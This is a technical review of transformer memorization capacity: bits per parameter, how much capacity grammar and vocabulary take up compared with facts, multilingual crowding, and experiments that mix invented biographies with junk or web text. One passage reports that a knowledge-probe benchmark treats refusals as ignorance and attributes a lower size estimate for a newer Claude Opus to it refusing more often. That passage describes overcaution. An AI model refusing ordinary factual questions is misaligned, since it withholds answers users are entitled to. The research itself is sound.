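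In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found a capacity of between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter using random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. They presented some sequences far more often than others, and the rarest appeared only about 40 times in their longest runs. They counted a sequence as fully memorized once the network predicted 90% of its digits, with no partial credit below that threshold.

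Counting only answers can't fully explain Song and Ye's low figure. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) also counted only answers, using random facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, searched widely for good training settings, and looked for the smallest network that learned every fact. At their larger sizes, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Training length and tuning therefore probably explain much of the difference.

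| Study | What the network stored | What counted | Network sizes | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | names and attributes | 1 million to 500 million parameters | 2 (1 after 100 exposures) |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | every token | 100,000 to 20 million parameters | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random three-part facts | the object | a few hundred to about 320,000 parameters | 2.0 to 2.2 at the larger sizes |
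| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary sequences | sequences at least 90% correct | up to 57 million parameters | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | random answers | the answer | two layers, 10 to 1,000 units wide in the main experiments | 0.785 |

The most relevant figure for factual knowledge is 2 bits per parameter. It comes from data that resemble facts in sentences, and Basareh and colleagues found nearly the same number using different data and up to 40 times as many exposures.

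### Width, depth and the embedding table

Basareh and colleagues nevertheless present their results as a challenge to the idea that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. In their one-layer networks, the width needed to store N facts grew only with the logarithm of N:

d = 2.756·ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Here d is the network's width, the length of the list of numbers, or embedding, that represents each token inside the network. The datasets ranged from 45 to 49,920 facts, and a width of about 19 was enough for the largest. The formula means that capacity grows exponentially with width, and the paper suggests that language models may hold substantially more facts than earlier estimates.

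That suggestion looks much weaker once you count every parameter. The largest dataset had 16,640 people, places or things, each with its own token and so its own row in the embedding table. Specifying one of these 16,640 objects takes about 14 bits, so the whole dataset holds about 700,000 bits. Dividing by only the 4,617 parameters outside the table gives about 150 bits per parameter, but including the table's roughly 316,000 parameters brings this down to 2.2. The table grew in proportion to the number of facts, even though the width hardly grew.

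Real language models can't grow this way, because their vocabulary is fixed and most names span several tokens. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of tokens by a factor of 48, and the necessary width rose from 6 to about 45. With less room in the table, the rest of the network had to hold more. They say they haven't tested whether the logarithmic law holds with a table of fixed size.

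In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain how facts can end up in the embedding table. In their single-layer networks, a person's embedding is approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of that person's attributes, and the layer above selects the attribute needed to answer the question. To test this, they froze that layer and wrote embeddings for a new set of facts. The network answered questions about the new facts without further training, so the frozen layer could not have been storing the old ones. They prove that each embedding needs only about R·log N dimensions for N subjects with R attributes each. But because there are N embeddings, they report that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a network that stores facts in its other layers.

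In experiments by Basareh and colleagues, adding layers increased capacity less than adding width did. At a width of 8, capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers, in networks of up to 16 layers. But the deeper networks used most of their training allowance and might have stored more with a larger one. With careful tuning, a smaller network was enough when each relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, or when some facts followed from others. This advantage disappeared when tuning was limited to the learning rate and batch size. Since many real facts are related, measurements on independent facts probably understate how many a well-trained network could hold.

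### How fast a network fills up

The number of exposures needed to memorise a fact also changes during training. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks needed fewer exposures to memorise rarer sequences, which they tended to learn later. In their 12-layer networks, a sequence ten times rarer took about a fifth as many exposures. To check that experience was the cause, they replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some new sequences after a single exposure. Since the sequences were made of random digits, a better grasp of language can't explain the faster learning.

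Allen-Zhu and Li's exposure counts come from networks trained from random weights. A language model already trained on billions of sentences may need fewer exposures to store a new fact.

Filling a network has the opposite effect. Song and Ye found that the number of passes through the data needed to memorise random answers depended almost entirely on f, the size of the dataset as a fraction of the network's estimated capacity:

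passes ≈ 12.07·e^(11.1·f)

The measurements ran from about 2% to 51% of capacity. According to this fit, a network takes about 37 passes to memorise a dataset that fills a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 for one that fills half. Because a fuller network needs more passes, it is hard to tell whether a network that fails to memorise a dataset had too few passes or too little capacity.

### Whether deployed models are full

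A model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, but it is 14 times the size of the largest network in Allen-Zhu and Li's main runs. If the measured rates hold at that size, its capacity would be as follows.

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model | Number of 10-bit facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 2.5 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion bits | 1.4 billion |
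| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits | 700 million |
| Biographies, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits | 490 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain at most 20.5 billion words, and they believe those words hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That limit works out to about 0.7 bits per word, a rate nobody has measured. At one bit per word, 20.5 billion words would hold 20.5 billion bits, which exceeds the limit.

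By contrast, Lu and colleagues estimate that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues object that Lu's team trained for 50 to 200 passes through the data, although that team's results kept improving up to about 1,000. Neither estimate is firm enough to settle whether general knowledge fits in a 7-billion-parameter model.

The amount of training text makes it more plausible that capacity limits what a model learns. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 940 tokens, which is more than a page of print. Web text surely contains more than one bit per page to learn, if surface statistics count as well as facts. But much of it is repetitive, and many of its rarer details may appear too few times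 for the model to learn them. The biography networks had nothing else to store, and they held far fewer facts when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in junk text. The arithmetic therefore gives a ceiling for facts but doesn't show how close a real model comes to it.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li estimates the size of deployed models from the facts they can recall. The test started with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size. For example, a question went into the fourth tier if the fourth model could answer it and the third could not. After removing ambiguous questions, he kept 1,311.

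Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Some were much further off, such as an estimate of 18 billion parameters for a model with 109 billion. For a model of undisclosed size, the 90% range runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

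Li built the test in a way that favours a close fit between model size and knowledge. He dropped questions that a smaller sorting model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which removed some of the evidence against such a fit. Five of the sorting models are also among the 93 models. Li reports that the fit hardly changes when he predicts each model from the others, but this check doesn't correct for the selection of questions. He also says that the curve rests on only two points above a trillion parameters.

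Refusals also distort the estimates, because the test scores them as ignorance. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Li credits two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, with finding that an earlier version of the work did not score answers as described, and that its estimates for leading models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. He has since dropped the penalty.

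The answers to Li's 1,400 questions take up almost no capacity. At about 10 bits each, they would fit in 7,000 parameters. The size estimates come from the fitted curve, which works if a model that knows one obscure fact usually knows a great many others that are about as obscure. The test therefore can't measure how many bits a model holds or how much room it has left.

The rise in scores with size also does not prove that smaller models have reached their capacity, because two other differences could explain it. Larger models often train on more text, and Nguyen and colleagues found that larger networks memorise after fewer presentations.

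Somewhat better evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Across 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores, and the number used for each token explained 41%. This fits with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that ordinary networks stored only 1.3 times as much as networks of the same total size with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Recall of obscure facts thus seems to depend more on how much a model can store than on how much it computes per token, as we would expect if storage were the limit. However, developers may also train models with more total parameters on more text.

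## Measuring what fluent language takes up

At the rate Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 14 billion bits. How much of that remains for facts depends on how much language takes up, which nobody has measured directly in a model trained on ordinary text. Researchers have estimated it indirectly by adding up what human speakers know, looking for the smallest networks that write well, and tracking how much text a network needs to master grammar. By all of these measures, core grammar appears to take up little capacity. How much surface statistics take up is still almost entirely unknown.

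### A speaker's knowledge in bits

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a deliberately rough estimate of how much an adult knows about English. For each kind of knowledge, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning. The last column below converts their best guesses to parameter counts, assuming 2 bits per parameter.

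| Kind of knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) | Parameters for the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 375 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 | 200,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 | about 350 |
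| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 | about 6.2 million |

Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for syntax is small, at 697 bits. They added up the bits needed to pick out the right way of grouping the words in each of 111 textbook sentences that cover the main structures of English. A sentence of *l* words has C(*l* − 1) possible groupings, where C(n) = (2n)! / (n!(n + 1)!). "Jill's sister cried" has two, so it needs one bit, while an eleven-word sentence has 16,796 and needs about 14 bits.

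The estimate covers only part of what a linguist would call grammar. For example, knowing how to group the words in "Jill's sister cried" doesn't include knowing that "cried" rarely takes an object. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, syntax would still make up only about 5% of the total.

Word meaning accounts for nearly all the rest. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Locating the region takes about one bit per dimension, which comes to 300 bits per word and 12 million bits in total. (Their formula for the entropy of a many-dimensional bell curve appears to lack a square. Restoring it would double the total to 24 million bits, still below their high estimate.) For the low estimate, they assumed that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match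 them to words.

Some of this information is arguably factual knowledge. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts word meaning as part of language, as Mahowald and colleagues do, but 300 bits about "accordion" presumably include a good deal about what an accordion is. If word meanings count as facts, the rest of the language takes up less than half a million bits.

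Even with meanings included, fluent language would take up six million parameters, less than 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The same space would hold about 1.25 million ten-bit facts, out of the 1.4 billion that the whole model could hold.

The conversion is only suggestive. The rate of 2 bits per parameter comes from networks that stored random facts, and nobody has shown that networks store grammar as densely. The estimate also covers only the information that specifies the rules, not the parameters a network needs to apply them to new sentences.

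More seriously, Mollica and Piantadosi left out knowledge of which words are likely to follow which. They couldn't count it because knowledge of the probability of "Mary walks" overlaps with knowledge of the probability of "John walks", and both overlap with knowledge of the verb's meaning. They also left out discourse relations and pragmatics, the knowledge of how people use language in context. The omitted knowledge includes much of the surface statistics that a language model learns.

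### How small a fluent network can be

In 2023, models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely keep a text coherent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English itself was too hard for these models or whether ordinary training text covered too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. To keep the stories varied, they included in each request three random words from a list of about 1,500. They then trained small networks on the stories and had GPT-4 grade the networks' continuations for grammar, creativity and consistency.

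Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters generated several paragraphs of fluent, nearly flawless English. In one comparison, a 28-million-parameter network continued a story about a bowl of soup sensibly, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 had a character complain that soup should be "fresh like your daughter". Even a 2.5-million-parameter network finished a sentence about tired Alice with "to bed", although it later had Alice introduce herself as Daisy.

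These results offer a rough check on the conversion from bits to parameters. At Mollica and Piantadosi's rates, a vocabulary of 1,500 words would take about 470,000 bits, or 235,000 parameters. The 2.5-million-parameter network is more than ten times that size. The comparison doesn't prove the conversion wrong, because the network had to learn stories as well as words and may not have used all its capacity. But it wouldn't be surprising if the estimate were ten times too low. In that case, an adult's English would take about 60 million parameters, which is under 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

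Eldan and Li suggest that small models trained on ordinary text may be overwhelmed by the variety of information they have to store. Facts and variety would then crowd out fluency, the reverse of this report's hypothesis. However, TinyStories doesn't isolate the cause, because the dataset leaves out rare words, specialised topics, unusual formats and most facts at the same time.

Later small models do well on grammar without such restricted training data. The standard test is BLiMP, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by one small edit that makes one of them unacceptable, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters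 trained on general text, scores 79%. The grammar evidently fits in a network of that size, though BLiMP doesn't test whether a model can keep a story coherent.

Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, compared 23 models from seven families, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Their linguistic competence score averages results on tests of vocabulary, grammar (BLiMP) and sentence meaning. Their internal factual knowledge score averages results on two question sets that models answer without supporting text. Each tenfold increase in size added about 14 percentage points to the factual score and about 7 to the linguistic one.

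The linguistic average combines parts that differ greatly. These are the scores of the smallest and largest models from three of the families.

| Model | Grammar (BLiMP) | Sentence meaning | Internal factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 79.1% | 41.4% | 23.4% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 80.2% | 45.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 81.8% | 55.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 82.9% | 80.7% | 42.9% |
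| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 82.2% | 59.0% | 31.9% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 81.2% | 74.3% | 57.8% |

Grammar scores barely rise, and most of the growth in the linguistic score comes from tests of sentence meaning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest models score at about chance on some of these tests. This may be because they don't understand the sentences, but it may equally be because they can't reason about them or follow the test's format. The factual score also measures more than factual knowledge, since one of its two question sets, TruthfulQA, rewards models for avoiding popular misconceptions.

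Collado-Montañez and colleagues conclude that gains in linguistic competence diminish beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters while factual knowledge keeps growing. Their significance tests don't support that contrast. Neither score rose significantly between medium-sized models and the largest ones, and the evidence for a rise was slightly stronger for language (p = 0.062) than for facts (p = 0.078). The scores in the grammar column are better evidence that grammar takes up little capacity.

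Other comparisons of model size and grammar give conflicting results. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a contest to train models on about as much text as a child might encounter. Larger models did not generally do better on BLiMP, and the best entries beat Llama 2, a far larger model, by a wide margin on island effects. These are restrictions on forming questions, such as the one that rules out "What did you leave because Mary bought?" But on *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a similar benchmark for Quebec French, accuracy rose clearly with the logarithm of model size. Models are trained on less Quebec French than standard English, and larger networks tend to learn more from each exposure, so size may help most when text is scarce.

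### What grammar tests leave out

A flat BLiMP score shows that the grammar in BLiMP fits into a small network, but not how much of a large network's capacity language takes up. A model could use billions of bits for collocations and house styles without changing its preference for "themselves" over "herself".

BLiMP covers only the parts of grammar that linguists can turn into pairs of sentences, and it gives every set of pairs the same weight. *The Grammar of Transformers* collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers and found median accuracies above 85% for every kind of agreement. The medians were below 75% for island effects, quantifiers, the arguments that verbs take, and several other phenomena that depend partly on meaning. The best model matched or beat human accuracy in seven of the eleven categories the review compared.

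Earlier surveys that the review draws on report that language models have trouble with rare constructions. Models also often do worse on agreement and other phenomena when the sentences contain rare or invented words. These weaknesses matter for capacity because a network has to store many rare constructions one at a time, like facts. A test that leaves most of them out will make linguistic knowledge look more compact than it is.

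The review leaves open whether larger models get better at grammar because they generalise better or because they memorise more instances. The difference is crucial for capacity because a better rule might take up almost no room, while a long list of memorised instances could take up a great deal. Evidence on languages other than English is also limited, since 69% of the 337 articles study only English. In results outside the benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale that rates languages by how well digital resources cover them.

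### How much text grammar needs

The amount of text a network needs to learn something can set an upper limit on the space that what it learns takes up, though the two are different quantities.

RoBERTa is a model that learns by filling in missing words. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared versions of it trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. To see what each version had learned, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read features such as parts of speech from its internal states. About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the achievable improvement in syntax. Probes for features of meaning were still improving slightly at 100 million words.

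Results on BLiMP were similar. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and more data narrowed that gap by only 6 points. The models made most of their improvement on agreement between 1 million and 10 million words. They needed up to 100 million to learn island effects and other long-distance patterns, probably because these are rarer and span more words. None of the models did well on the quantifier tests.

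Models needed far more text to learn commonsense knowledge. When working out which noun a pronoun refers to required common sense, probe scores improved substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Scores on most of the language-understanding tasks rose fastest beyond 1 billion words and showed no sign of stopping at 30 billion.

A network can't learn more information about English from a text than the text contains. Encoding words by their frequency alone takes about 10 bits per word, so 10 million words contain at most about 100 million bits. Whatever the syntax probes detected after 10 million words must fit within that limit. At 2 bits per parameter, it would fill 50 million parameters, or 0.7% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Allowing 100 million words, to include the long-distance patterns, raises the limit to 7%. The share actually used must be much lower, because most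 of the information in a text concerns its subject. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of how people or networks represent grammar. But it applies only to what a network can learn from that much text, so it places no limit on the space taken up by surface statistics learned from the trillions of words that follow.

Zhang and colleagues mention that Raffel and colleagues found a different model did about as well on similar tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion, when both versions trained for the same number of steps. This complicates the comparison between grammar and commonsense, because part of the apparent need for more text may be a need for longer training. However, *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a benchmark for Romanian grammar, found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training text, even when the number of training steps stayed the same.

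### Language before facts

Researchers can also follow one model through training by testing its checkpoints, the copies its developers saved. The figures in such studies count every token the model processes, so they aren't directly comparable with the number of words in a dataset that a model trains on repeatedly.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested 34 checkpoints from models of eight sizes over about 300 billion tokens of training. Formal linguistic competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, just over 1% of the way through. Functional competence, which includes world knowledge and reasoning, continued to develop. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found the change a little later, between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens, when the text its model generated became markedly more acceptable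 and the model began to write well-formed prose. Tests of mathematics, world knowledge and commonsense reasoning showed no matching jump.

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tested Pythia, a family of models with many public checkpoints, on simple word-form rules, for example by comparing the probabilities of "books" and "book" after "I love". Models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters both started to learn such rules by about 100 million tokens, and learning levelled off across the family between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. If these rules took up a large part of the smaller network, it would probably have more trouble learning them than a network 170 times its size.

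The same study found that the models' internal representations of words settled only after 100 billion tokens, and concluded that models learn word forms before meanings. That conclusion is less convincing because the study measures how closely a word's representation resembles the final one, and representations can keep shifting for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as changes in the size of the training steps.

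There is strong evidence that networks learn grammar early, but as the theory showed, how early they learn it has no fixed relation to how much capacity it takes up. The early phase can still hold back facts in another way, as experiments by Zucchet and colleagues show. Their networks went through a plateau before learning any individual facts. Its length grew as the number of people in the training data raised to the power of 0.81, so ten times as many people made the plateau about six and a half times as long.

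To recall a person's birthplace, a network has to connect the place where it predicts the answer with the person's name earlier in the text. It does this through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens. Zucchet and colleagues saved one network's attention patterns at various stages of training, then imposed them on a new network that was learning from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau. This suggests that the original network spent the plateau learning where to find names, and that a shortage of space didn't cause the delay.

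Learning was slower with attention patterns from very early in training than with patterns from an untrained network. At that early stage, the network was attending to phrases such as "is a native of", which indicate that a city comes next but not which city. Learning the general form of biographies had temporarily drawn attention away from the names. So an early focus on general patterns can delay the learning of facts without reducing the capacity available for them. The plateau in learning was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, apparently because the network could learn to look up names from the common cases and then apply this to the rare ones.

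### Many languages in one network

A single language may take up little of a model's capacity, but some models have to learn dozens. Conneau and colleagues (2020) studied models that learned many languages at once, and the resulting problem is usually called by their term, the curse of multilinguality. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their findings. At first, adding languages helps those with little text, especially if the model also learns a related language with plenty of it. But if a model of fixed size learns too many, the languages compete for its parameters, and performance falls on those with the most text. A larger model can handle more languages.

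Whether many languages can fill a model depends largely on how much they share. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which a model with 270 million parameters learned 75 languages. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 540 million bits. By Mollica and Piantadosi's estimates, if each language needed its own 12.5 million bits, all 75 would take about 940 million, more than the model could hold. If the languages shared one set of word meanings and each added only its own sounds, word forms, word frequencies and syntax, the total would be about 48 million bits, less than a tenth of the model's capacity.

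*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested whether the problem comes from the amount of data. Lexical normalization means replacing informal spellings, such as "tmrw", with standard ones. When the pool of training text grew with the number of languages, performance peaked at an average of 2.5 languages and had dropped by about 40% at twelve. When the total amount of text was fixed, performance peaked at 2.1 languages and dropped by about 52%. Adding text softened the decline but didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't show that the model ran out of room, because languages may also have interfered with one another, or each may have received too little training. The study groups all these possibilities under "capacity".

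*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures* attributes the curse of multilinguality partly to models' limited capacity and partly to mixtures that give too much influence to languages with low-quality text. On this account, the number of languages isn't itself the main problem.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's representation space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to represent them all equally well. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then require no more extra capacity than going from 1 to 10. The study also found a curse of multilinguality in real models, but its strength varied with the data, the computing power and the method of evaluation.

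The theorem concerns the space of representations, but a model also needs parameters that map each language's words into that space. This difference also mattered in the one-layer networks of Basareh and colleagues, where the embedding table grew much faster than the width. The space can therefore grow logarithmically while the storage a model needs rises steadily with every new vocabulary.

Crowding can also make representations less distinct without removing any of them. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) raises the possibility that the words of each language occupy a narrower region in a multilingual model than in a monolingual one, which might make it harder to separate the senses of an ambiguous word.

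The best argument that linguistic regularities take up a lot of capacity comes from multilingual models, since each new language adds its own vocabulary and collocations. But the declines that studies find as languages are added are mostly in handling language, not in recalling facts. Text in a new language also contains new facts, because French websites report things that English ones don't. To separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more facts, an experimenter could translate the same invented biographies into more and more languages, keep the number of exposures to each fact constant, and test whether the model begins to forget birthplaces.

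## Training experiments that mix facts with other text

Researchers can test for competition directly by training a network on a known set of facts mixed with other text, then counting how many of the facts it stores. In the experiments below, the other text often kept a network from learning material that it had ample capacity to store. It is harder to tell whether the other text used up capacity or only interfered with learning.

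### Useful biographies among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on mixtures in which an eighth of the tokens came from biographies they wanted the network to store. The rest came from biographies of another 100 million invented people, which they call junk. The junk followed the same format, so it contained no extra language to learn. Training still repeated each useful biography 100 times, so the runs were eight times as long as runs without junk.

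At 100 exposures, the junk reduced storage of useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Longer training recovered much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li report a reduction of only 1.3 times at 1,000 exposures, but this compares 1,000 exposures with junk to 100 without it. Networks trained without junk store about twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100, so the reduction at 1,000 exposures is about 2.6 times. The last column below converts Allen-Zhu and Li's factors to bits per parameter, counting 100 exposures without junk as 1 bit.

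| Other text in the mixture | Exposures to useful facts | Bits per parameter, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 1 |
| none | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million people | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 0.33 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 0.67 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
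| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | 1 |

At 100 exposures, memorized junk can't account for the missing capacity, because networks learn next to nothing about a person from one or two exposures, and junk people appeared no more often than that on average. With 50,000 useful people, 100 exposures each make 5 million useful biographies and seven times as many junk ones. Those 35 million junk biographies were spread over 100 million people, so each person appeared 0.35 times on average, and most never appeared. With 200,000 useful people, the average was 1.4 times. (A footnote in the paper gives 0.05 and 0.2 times, apparently because it leaves out the factor of seven.)

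Marginal value doesn't explain the loss either. Each person in the useful data appeared 70 to 290 times as often as each person in the junk data, so an ideal learner would have stored the useful facts first and lost none of them to the junk.

The most informative run, with repetitive text, had the same share of useful text and the same average gap between exposures, yet the network stored as much as it did without junk. So the damage came from other text that kept introducing material the network couldn't predict, not from dilution or waiting. Each unfamiliar biography produces a high loss and a large update towards an answer that may never come up again. When the other text covers only 1,000 people, the network soon learns all the answers and the updates become small. Huang and colleagues' theorem describes a similar pattern, in which common tasks disturb the network only through what it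 hasn't yet learned about them.

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. It added no capacity or exposures, but it cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Without the marker, the network can't distinguish useful biographies from junk until it has learned the name, and the best prediction for an unfamiliar name gives every city equal probability. Junk probably pushes the network towards that prediction for every name, including those in useful biographies. A marker would let the network learn to make different predictions for marked and unmarked text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same benefit by putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of each document, without labelling which domains are reliable.

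All this suggests interference rather than a shortage of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't track whether networks forgot a biography between exposures, so the overwriting is still an inference. Limited storage may also explain part of the gap that remains at 1,000 exposures, because by then each junk person has appeared between 3.5 and 14 times.

### Biographies in web text

Random biographies are unusual filler because a network gains almost nothing by learning them. Gu and colleagues instead used web text, which contains much that is worth learning. They wanted to know how much a model can learn from a very small part of its training data, such as Wikipedia. In the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models, less than 0.1% of the tokens come from Wikipedia and over 95% come from the web.

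The researchers mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, they had each model complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only exact answers as correct. The results below are average recall over three runs for a 70-million-parameter model trained for 32 billion tokens on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies.

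| Mixing ratio | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Guessing would score 0.44%, so at a ratio of 0.2 the model had learned nothing about individuals, even though biographies made up a fifth of its training text. Similarly, at a fixed ratio, recall stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump isn't an artefact of scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

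The facts would have fitted easily in the model. Each biography drew on 33,600 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers, which gives about 53 trillion combinations, or 45.6 bits per person. (Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 47.6 bits includes a wider range of birth years and a random pronoun.) The 320,000 biographies therefore contain 14.6 million bits, or 17.5 million with the names. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 140 million bits. Vocabulary tables make up much of a small Pythia model, but even the roughly 19 million parameters outside them could hold 38 million bits.

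Another set of runs confirms this without relying on the 2-bit rate. Gu and colleagues trained the same model at three mixing ratios and adjusted the training length so that each biography appeared about 400 times at each ratio.

| Mixing ratio | Tokens of web text | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51.2 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 19.2 billion | 39.7% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 billion | 87.1% |

With exposures held fixed, the model recalled almost nothing in one case and nearly everything in another, so the web text clearly caused the difference. But the result doesn't show whether the language or the facts in that text mattered, and it doesn't rule out interference, which would also weaken with less web text.

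Longer training helped very little at low ratios. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens, which gave each biography about 3,000 exposures, and recall was still near zero. They also measured how many training steps the model needed to reach 40% recall. For ratios between 0.3 and 0.55, the number of steps T roughly followed

T ∝ r^(−3.84)

where r is the mixing ratio. By this fit, halving the ratio takes about 14 times as many steps, and so about seven times as many exposures. At a ratio of 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the formula predicts.

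Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, by contrast, recovered many of their useful facts by 1,000 exposures. Marginal value explains the difference well. An ideal learner has little reason to give up useful facts for random junk, however long training lasts. With web text, a small network always has something better to store than a rare biography, so extra training doesn't help. Interference could also explain the difference if a small network never finishes learning the web text and updates from that text keep overwriting the biographies.

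Experiments on skills also fit the idea that networks rank material by its value per bit. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a dataset of mathematical web pages, where they made up less than 0.02% of the total. When this dataset supplied half of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model solved 60% of new problems after fewer than 3,500 different examples. By contrast, recall of biographies was at chance when they made up 20% of the text. A procedure for finding a maximum is compact and works on any list, while a network has to store every birthplace separately. Models also failed to learn the skill below a threshold.

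Other runs fit the theory less well. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold in the mixing ratio for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 biographies and only 1 billion training tokens in total. At roughly 10 bits per token, all of that text would come to about 10 billion bits, and the model could hold nearly 14 billion, so the web text can't have filled it. All the runs were also the same length, so a higher ratio meant more exposures to each biography. At this size, the threshold probably reflects how fast the model learns rather than how much it can hold.

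### The threshold frequency, measured

The theory also predicts how quickly the threshold frequency falls as models grow. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with very unequal frequencies and made them 1% of the mixture in total. They went through the groups from most to least common and took the threshold to be the frequency of the first group with recall below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with the predicted 1.28.

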